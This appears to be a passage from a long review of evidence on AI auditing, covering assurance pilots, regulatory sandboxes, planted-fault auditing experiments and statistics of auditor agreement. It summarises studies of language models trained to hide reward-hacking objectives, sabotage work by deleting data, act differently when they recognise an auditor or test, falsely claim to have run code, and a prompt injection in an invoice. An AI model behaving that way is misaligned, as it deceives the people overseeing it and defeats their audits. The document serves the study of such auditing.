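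The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model could easily have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its designers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Staff turnover made both cases harder to reconstruct, and the housing tool had been through three teams.

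Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable before anyone builds the system, when a bad idea is easier to stop. This is plausible, but the tagging tool's owners had abandoned it before the interviews, and people who know that a project failed can usually find early warning signs. The conclusion would be more convincing if the method correctly predicted which of a group of new projects would fail.

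Members of the research team ran both trials and knew what every question was meant to find, so the trials can't show whether an outside auditor would understand the instructions or reach the same grades. Two researchers separately coded three interview transcripts and largely agreed, but they compared only the interview themes, not the systems' grades.

They also collected no data, model results or documents from either organisation, although their method calls for all of these. The trials are therefore mainly evidence about the interviews. If they had applied the method strictly, they might have given both systems its lowest rating, for inadequate access.

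The researchers also interviewed six experts, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. Three had experience at large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car company and one worked at a non-profit. After a ten-minute presentation, most thought the method was comprehensive and that professionals could learn it easily. The experts disagreed about how often auditors would make mistakes with it, and some warned that those mistakes could be severe.

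One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business better. Another found the method too high-level. These objections are useful, but none of the six had tried the method on a system, so their praise is weak evidence that it works. (PwC, which sells AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that funded part of the research.)

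### Pilots in Germany

In 2025, Germany's Federal Network Agency, its data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse simulated a regulatory sandbox with two medical device companies. In such a sandbox, companies develop and try out AI under the guidance of public authorities. The AI Act requires each member state to set one up, alone or with others. The final report, ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* ("accompanying research on the AI sandbox pilot project"), was published in March 2026.

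The sandbox ran for about five months, but nobody tested either product. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it was sure it could legally use. The participants instead worked on how the AI Act interacts with medical device and data protection law, and each company received a report with recommendations and a roadmap. Companies had mainly hoped for advice, but a sandbox is only allowed to explain what regulators expect, not to give legal advice in the strict sense.

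ZEVEDI recommends checking whether usable data exists before admitting a company to future sandboxes. This is the most useful lesson for auditors, because this check would have revealed the pilot's main obstacle at the start. ZEVEDI is a research network of Hesse's universities, funded by the ministry that helped run the pilot, so its very positive account of the cooperation deserves some caution.

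Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies are supposed to take reports from real sandboxes into account in the company's favour. If a sandbox can end without a single test, as this one did, a notified body should look closely at what the company did there.

There is little public evidence on trials of the MISSION KI standard. *TrustifAI*, a page from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists five medical and healthcare fields in which the center is trying out test methods for MISSION KI, including skin cancer detection and forecasts of demand for ambulances. It gives no results. Several of these uses are also very different from the low-risk products the finished standard covers. Success in trials with hospital data and a research institute's staff wouldn't show that a start-up could apply the standard on its own.

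In another German trial, QuantPi assessed a system that recommends candidates on the recruitment platform Stepstone, with TÜV AI.Lab also involved. *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, published by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, reports that the main lesson was the need for large and representative datasets. QuantPi's head of policy also says that inconsistency is typically the first problem to appear in generative AI, with a small change in wording or language leading to a materially different answer. An auditor would miss this inconsistency by asking each question only once.

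### British announcements

The British examples are mostly companies' announcements about their own work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs programmes in which companies can try out AI. In November 2025, Advai announced that it was working with the FCA on one of them, AI Live Testing. The announcement describes this work as a way to shape good practice but does not report how well any audit performed.

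FF News' *Aveni Proves Real-time Agent Assurance in FCA’s Inaugural Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) carries a similar announcement from Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms. Aveni tested its own assurance product in the FCA's sandbox and declared the pilot a success, so this is first-party evidence, even though a regulator provided the sandbox.

The UK government also publishes case studies that assurance companies write themselves. One of these, Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, describes attempts to fool a facial verification system with manipulated images. The description of the technique is helpful, but its publication on a government website doesn't mean that the government funded the work as a pilot or judged that the technique works.

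### What a client can confirm

Auditees in several pilots recognised the problems that testers raised, and some acted on them. The wealth manager added information about its documents and their validity so that staff could check the assistant's answers. These reactions support the method, because a client can often confirm a reported fault by checking the reply or the source document.

But a client usually can't tell whether the tester missed something. If Advai overlooked a way to get scams past CheckMate, neither Advai nor its client would know, and both would still be satisfied. The pilots show that outside testers can carry out these methods and produce findings that auditees accept. To show that the findings are accurate, someone would need to know the right answer in advance, have a second team repeat the work, or monitor the system after the audit.

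Following up would be the easiest of these to add in Singapore. IMDA could ask the original 17 organisations which serious errors their users have reported since May 2025, and the testers could check how many of those errors their tests had found. The organisations would have to share some embarrassing information, but IMDA could publish the total without naming them.

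## Experiments that check whether auditors find known faults

A planted-fault experiment can show how often an auditor misses a fault, which clients usually can't see. A researcher puts a fault into a system, hands the system to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compares their findings with the known answer. Laboratories similarly test their methods on water with a known amount of lead.

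Suppose a researcher altered a copy of the triage aid so that it overlooked messages with mistakes typical of second-language writers. Auditors would get the copy, a fixed number of hours and the access a normal client would give. Some should get an unaltered copy instead, because otherwise an auditor who always reports a fault would get a perfect score. The researcher must also decide beforehand what counts as finding the fault. A report that "the tool treats some patients worse than others" would be true but too vague to help the developer much.

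Most published experiments that check whether auditors find known faults use language models that researchers have trained to behave badly, because AI companies want to know whether they would notice harmful behavior in their own models. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an ordinary commercial application.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a blind auditing game for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task well. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

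The four teams had different access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares two of them. The team that had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies (black-box access) did not. This fits the argument by Casper and colleagues (2024) that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. But the team with less access may have been unlucky or less skilled. Even if all four teams had worked under equal conditions, three successes in four attempts would fit a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

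More games with people would narrow that range only slowly, because nobody can play again after learning the answer and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The agents depended on a search engine for the training data and on interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, and a black-box auditor has neither. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate the agent's ability.

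Audits in the same project were much easier when the auditor knew what to look for. An agent given the name of a behaviour wrote tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. An agent without that hint held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

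### Fifty-six faulty models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of faults by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta has released openly. The behaviours included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they made four versions of the model by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

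An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, since a client given ten possible faults would still have to work out which one was real. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably find more.

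| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text outside a chat), with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's reply), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
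| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest) | 22.3% |

The three best tools count as black-box because they never look inside the model. But to use them, an auditor needs control over the raw text around a conversation, which a finished product's chat window doesn't provide. An auditor testing an airport's chatbot, for example, would have to ask for that control.

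Five tools that look inside the model raised the average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker concealment training. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Honesty steering did worst, partly because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

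The way a researcher plants a fault matters at least as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The models in the hardest group had learned the behaviours from example conversations instead of descriptions and had been trained more strongly to conceal them. Someone who wanted an audit method to look good could therefore more than double its measured detection rate by choosing the easier training method.

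Detection rates also varied greatly from one behaviour to another:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri |
| Criticises specific AI laws (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with prefilling and a helper |

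Petri made the agent better at finding one fault and worse at finding another. Agents that read its reports asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't, and often used those questions to follow up ideas from the reports. A human auditor who starts from a standard checklist could easily make the same mistake and investigate too little beyond it.

Some agents also misread the evidence they had. One planted behaviour makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the fault.

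A detection rate means little if a model barely shows its planted behaviour, because an auditor who finds nothing may be right. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore chose the seven AuditBench models for their experiment according to how clearly each showed its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their 56 main models and found that each showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

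### Clean models and false alarms

The AuditBench agent always had to make ten guesses, so its results can't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a model without a planted quirk and had an AI judge check its answers for confessions to each of 14 quirks. For 12 of the quirks, the judge counted at most 1.5% of the answers as confessions. For the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and promoting itself, it counted up to 16.5%, largely because the model often made up a goal when pressed to name one. The judge looked for one named quirk at a time, so an auditor who was free to report any fault might raise more false alarms.

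If an audit had a false alarm rate of 16.5%, most of its alarms could be false. In the earlier example of 100 systems, 10 of them faulty, an audit with this rate that finds 70% of faults would fail 7 faulty systems and about 15 sound ones. Only about one in three of the failed systems would have a fault.

It can be hard to tell whether a reported error is real. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model looked for planted errors in documents. In one trial it reported six errors, none of them planted. The researchers did not establish whether it had invented them or had found real mistakes in the original document. Detection worked tolerably with up to 10 documents at a time but collapsed at 48. Certification companies that use AI to read a client's policies and risk records should probably test it on a set of documents of realistic size with a few planted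 errors.

The most realistic blind test that included clean models took place at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two models that had no such training. An Anthropic researcher who normally audits the company's models had two hours to classify all five, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated tool had generated.

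The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But with only three saboteurs, the result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% (0.37³ is about 0.05). The saboteurs also made no attempt to avoid detection.

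On its own, the automated tool identified only one of the three faults. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but its summaries left them out and its average scores hid them among thousands of less serious oddities. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages cause the same problem in the German grading schemes. The remedy is easy, since someone should only need to read the worst cases before signing a report.

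Human auditors can also fail to find faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI fail in specified ways, with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised the average share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%, but almost half of the participants (35 of 71) never succeeded under either condition.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

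Auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues measured whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of three resources: access to the model's inner workings (a), queries to the model (n) and computing power (c). For each combination they recorded the best score that any of their audit methods h achieved:

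P(a, n, c) = max over h of score(h; a, n, c)

If an auditor with little access and many queries reaches the same P as one with more access and fewer queries, the two combinations are interchangeable, and a regulator could let a company choose which to provide. Another method might do better with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

The main result is that the most useful resource depends on the task:

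| Audit task | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | More queries and computing power | Access |
| Detect a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another | Access | Computing power |
| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer | Further layers, computing power |

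More queries reduced the average error for the gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. Similarly, the auditors at DUO learned the most from better data on students' origins.

But when answers were swapped, auditors who saw only the classifier's predictions did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries they made. If the company runs the tests itself, as the AI Act's conditions on sensitive data may require, the auditor would therefore need some way to confirm that the answers belong to the questions.

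For lies, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no view of the model's internal layers. When they could see one layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Extra data therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access.

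These scores apply only to the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and extra data often made the result worse. An audit method that scores almost perfectly on known faults can therefore still be poor at finding unfamiliar ones.

There are other reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the charts show the best of 64 runs, selected on the same test data used to score them. A real auditor would also rarely have thousands of replies labelled as honest or false. The general pattern is more convincing than the exchange rates, and it suggests that laws should set access, data and computing power separately for each kind of audit.

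The experiment leaves out documents and staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. He thinks giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

### How many clean tests are enough

Auditors of ordinary applications often run a few hundred tests and find nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

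(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below this figure.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a person needs two minutes to check each reply, 300 tests take 10 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. Few clients will pay for 1,000 hours of checking, so auditors who want to rule out rare failures have to use automated judges. When n tests show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the judge catches only a share s of the real failures, that limit rises to 3/(s × n). With s at 50%, 300 tests with no detected failures rule out only rates above 2%.

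The rule also applies separately to each group of users. Suppose the triage aid catches all 300 urgent messages in a test, but only 15 of them come from patients writing in their second language. For those patients, the miss rate could still be as high as 18%. (The approximation gives 20%, because it is less accurate for small n.)

The tests must also be independent. If an auditor writes 30 slight variations of each of 10 messages, the 300 results may be little more informative than 10. Ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

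Finally, an auditor can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only if the test cases are a random sample of what users send. Hostile prompts are not such a sample, so finding no failures in 27,000 of them does not establish that rate. Targeted searches are still better for finding a rare fault, since one confirmed failure proves it exists. Ideally, an auditor should use both random samples and targeted searches and report the results separately.

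### When the model can tell who is asking

Even a random sample of real questions can mislead if the model answers auditors differently. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by changing only the user's apparent identity. Some AI tools pass the user's e-mail address to the model, so the researchers gave Claude models the names and e-mail addresses of 280 real or invented people. The models then predicted their own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

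The average effects were small. The model expressed less confidence about its own behaviour to well-known people in AI than to ordinary members of the public (by 1.4 percentage points) and gave them harsher grades (by 0.11 points out of 10). It refused both groups about equally often. Some individuals had much larger effects. With the Anthropic researcher who leads work on Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of the 24 models the researchers compared, 22 expressed less confidence when her name was used.

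An identity does not always have to be famous to have a large effect. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest overall effect among all 280 identities came from an invented person with an e-mail address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same person ranked only 37th on Claude, so this may be partly chance, but it suggests that an auditor's work e-mail could change the results of an audit.

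Let δ be the difference between the failure rate that ordinary users experience and the one that the auditor experiences. After n clean tests, the limit for ordinary users is then

3/n + δ.

Running more tests shrinks only the first term. If δ were, hypothetically, half a percentage point, the failure rate for ordinary users could still be as high as 0.51% after 30,000 tests without a failure, about 50 times the limit that the simple rule gives. The study mostly measured what models reported about themselves and how they graded, so it doesn't show how much failure rates change.

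Auditors can reduce the problem by running some of their tests from ordinary accounts and comparing the results. They can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal the effect, because the newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever mention the user's identity there. Other research has found that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which would raise δ in the same way. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations won't help auditors anticipate new problems (Krywko quotes both). Both are right, because auditors can use samples of real conversations to estimate how often known failures occur and designed tests to look for failures that haven't happened yet.

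For an application like the triage aid, δ is probably small. The developer can remove names and e-mail addresses before passing a message to the model, and an auditor can check that the developer does so.

### From planted faults to ordinary audits

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. In most of these experiments, the auditors also knew that there was probably something to find, so they may have looked harder than a commercial auditor who had found no faults at their last 20 clients.

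In other ways the experiments were harder than ordinary audits. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal their behaviours, but nobody trains a triage aid to hide the messages it misses. The agents also had to find a behaviour without knowing what to look for. A commercial auditor usually has stated criteria, such as a maximum miss rate for each group of patients, and mainly needs good data to check them. The 88% result and the experiment on gaps between groups are closer to this kind of work than the 13% result.

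Some evidence suggests that a method that works on planted faults can also find natural ones. Kane and colleagues briefly trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of the parameters. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up much faster. The method distinguished five models with planted faults from clean counterparts, which ten kinds of hostile prompts had failed to do. The researchers then tried it on Qwen3.6, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this habit. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of the habit as training all of them, but produced none of two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have.

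This result is encouraging, but it covers only a couple of natural faults. The method also requires the auditor to already suspect the behaviour and be able to train a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

None of these experiments tested a certification company, an accounting firm or any of the firms in Singapore's pilot, so those firms' detection rates remain unknown. Figures such as 35% or 58% can't be assumed to apply to them, because the same agent's results ranged from 1 in 16 to 15 in 16 depending on the fault and the tools. The comparisons are more likely to apply to these firms than the rates are. For example, the AuditBench agent did best when a helper model wrote varied prompts for its tools, and serious cases in Anthropic's blind test did not show up in the averages.

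Measuring a commercial firm's detection rate would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could prepare 20 faulty and 20 clean copies of applications like the triage aid and give each to a separate team. If each team spent 60 hours, as QuantPi did on the investment assistant, the testing would take 2,400 hours. If the teams found 14 of the 20 faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Buyers would learn more from even this wide range than from any certificate or pilot so far, and researchers could use the clean copies to estimate a false alarm rate.

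## Whether a second auditor would reach the same result

Nobody knows the correct audit result for most real AI systems, but a second auditor can still repeat the work. If the two auditors disagree about whether a system passes, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may still both have missed the same fault.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two auditors agree, but it can make them look more consistent than they are. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two AI auditors checked the same 805 attempts to reproduce published research results. One rejected 63 attempts and the other rejected 41. Even if they had rejected none of the same attempts, they would have agreed on 87% of cases, because each accepted more than 90% of them.

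Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better than chance the agreement is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the auditors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse than chance. For the 805 results, kappa could range from about −0.07, if the auditors' rejections didn't overlap, to 0.77, if one auditor rejected every result the other rejected.

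One of the few measurements with human assessors comes from Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Two people separately scored 15 security controls, such as limits on how often users can send requests, in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. Scores ran from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Counting any score above 0 as "present" gives this table:

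| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| A: absent | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The assessors agree on 23 of the 30 controls, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.767. By chance, both would say "present" with probability 17/30 × 18/30 and "absent" with probability 13/30 × 12/30, for a total chance agreement of 0.513. Kappa is therefore (0.767 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513), or 0.52, which means their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. With only 30 controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

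On the full scale from 0 to 3, ordinary kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as just as bad as a 0 against a 3. Graded scales therefore call for a weighted form, which penalises large differences more:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two scores. The assessors differed by 0.43 levels on average, compared with the 1.04 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.58. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference, and weighted kappa is 0.73. Unweighted kappa is 0.41.

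The same 30 pairs of scores can thus look mediocre or quite good, so a reader needs to know the weights to interpret the figure. Weighted kappa can also understate serious disagreement, because a difference of one level can change the verdict if the pass mark lies between a 1 and a 2.

### Where the two assessors differed

The assessors gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. They differed by more than one level only once, on scanning for software vulnerabilities in KServe, where the first assessor gave a 0 and the second gave a 2. For vLLM, the first assessor gave a 2 on the same control and the second gave a 1. A buyer who required at least a 2 on that control would have rejected KServe and accepted vLLM based on the first assessor's scores, and done the opposite based on the second's.

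Most disagreements arose when a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that the project followed it. For example, a security page may mention vulnerability scans without any sign that a failed scan stops a release. The assessors settled such cases by reviewing the evidence together and kept the lower score if the evidence was still unclear. Auditors could sensibly adopt this rule before they start instead of after they disagree.

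Disagreements between assessors could affect the final ratings more than Huang and colleagues expect. They think the differences are unlikely to dominate the ratings because nearly all were a single level, but in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor found a control that the other thought was missing altogether. Under the paper's rules, a zero on one essential control can be enough to give an attack the worst feasibility rating. The software always turns the same scores into the same ratings, but two assessors who enter different scores can still get different ratings.

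This task was also easier than most audits because the assessors had a list of files to check for each control and didn't have to interview anyone or design a test. Two teams applying a looser method, such as the rubric from Kim and colleagues, would probably agree less.

Legal judgements show a similar level of agreement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each excerpt of technical documentation from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.65. The paper calls this moderate but too low for strong conclusions. The experts were law students, law graduates and lawyers who had attended a training session, so experienced auditors might agree more.

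### AI models as auditors and graders

AI models can repeat an audit cheaply, so there is more evidence on how well they agree than on how well people do.

In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) had five models judge computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each judge saw the agent's instruction and a screenshot of the final state, then decided whether the agent had completed the task. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Agreement and accuracy were mostly higher on Mac tasks than on Windows and Linux tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models would probably be more accurate.

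In that study, every judge saw the same evidence. An automated auditor that also designs the test can differ from another in what it finds. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied this with Petri. One AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour in a target model, and other models grade the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers gave two auditor models the same instructions and the same targets, and ran each combination 20 times. The average scores were:

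| Target and behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, cheating on a coding task | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.5, cheating on a coding task | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, approving bad code under pressure | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4.5, approving bad code under pressure | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A client who used only GPT-5.6 Sol to test the two targets would have seen almost no cheating by either. Grok 4.5 provoked a fair amount from both, perhaps because it set up more tempting scenarios. OpenAI's safeguards also stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from running some tests of harmful requests, so the choice of model can determine which tests an auditor can run.

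The material the researchers gave the auditor mattered even more. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor and could look at a real codebase for inspiration, the cheating scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. Records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test raised the scores for every combination of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of this increase also appeared when the auditor got only the abstract of the paper about that test. When the description of cheating was worded differently, the records made no clear difference.

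Two audit firms could therefore use the same tool and models and reach opposite conclusions because one had pasted in an extra paragraph. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilots with several auditor models. Firms should also publish their exact instructions and materials, since nobody can repeat the audit without them.

Three models from different companies graded each conversation in this study. They agreed far more about how badly the target behaved (alpha between 0.63 and 0.75) than about how realistic the scenario was (alpha between −0.04 and 0.15). Slater and colleagues attribute the low figures to the narrow band in which most realism scores fell. Chance agreement is then high, as it was for the 805 research results, and alpha can be low even if the graders rarely differ by much.

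That explanation is plausible, but the ratings still don't help much in deciding which of two scenarios is more realistic. Realism matters because a target that recognises a test may behave better during it.

### When agreeing auditors are wrong together

The judges of computer-use agents agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. On the Windows tasks, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 7% of the tasks, but their kappa of 0.66 implies both were wrong on at least 18%. One likely reason for the shared mistakes is that the final screenshot often doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a case needs more evidence, which is good advice but won't catch cases where the judges agree on the wrong answer.

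Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

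n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/ρ, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the results were similar on two other sets of questions, where the nine judges were worth 2.4 and 2.5. None of the questions involved an audit, so the exact figures may not apply to audits.

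Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an audit report should state how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, as well as who controls the auditor and who could have altered the evidence. For instance, a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice that fools an AI purchasing agent may well fool an AI auditor built on the same model.

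Their formula shows how much a second auditor adds. If each auditor misses a share p of the faults and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Take an audit that misses 30% of faults:

| Correlation between the auditors' misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.39 (as among Kohli's judges) | 17% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% |

Auditors, including human ones, can also make the same errors even if they share no technology, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

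The benefit of a third or fourth auditor is harder to predict. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and any two of them both miss about 5%. If no auditor can find some of the faults, nine auditors could still all miss 4.6%. If faults simply vary in how hard they are to find, all nine might miss only 0.9%. Both possibilities fit the same data on pairs, so researchers would have to test groups of at least three auditors to distinguish them.

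The best remedy is probably a different kind of check, such as using ordinary code to compare invoices with orders and delivery records, or having a person redo the most important tests by hand. Code finds only what someone wrote it to find, but a trick that fools a language model won't work on code in the same way.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit, using a second AI agent from the same model family, would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They say this figure is based on assumed values and is not a measured detection rate. Under other values they consider plausible, it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

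### Faults in the audit's own software

Two auditors can also agree because they run the same faulty software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this kind of fault in their own work. They tested whether five public sets of safety questions measure what they are supposed to. Their method changes the questions slightly and checks whether a model's score changes only when it should. For example, the score should stay the same when only the layout changes, but it often should change when the meaning does.

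They describe five ways in which their software produced misleading numbers, or could have:

| Failure | Example | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A change never reaches the model | The software was meant to relabel the answer options in two question sets, but the model got the original questions every time | The model's score is stable |
| The software can't read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers about common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong | The model is often wrong |
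| The scoring doesn't follow the test's rules | A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype | The model is very fair |
| The error margin ignores which results belong together | The software resampled original and changed questions separately, and gave a result of 9.5 an interval 26.4 wide | The error margin is meaningful |
| The same number has two meanings | A model's score on a bias test didn't change when the questions swapped one social group for another | The test is broken, or the model is fair |

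The example in the fourth row is the weakest, because it comes from a model outside the main experiment and there is no direct comparison with the correct calculation. In the fifth row, the model got 34% of three-option questions right, which is about chance, so it may not have understood the questions.

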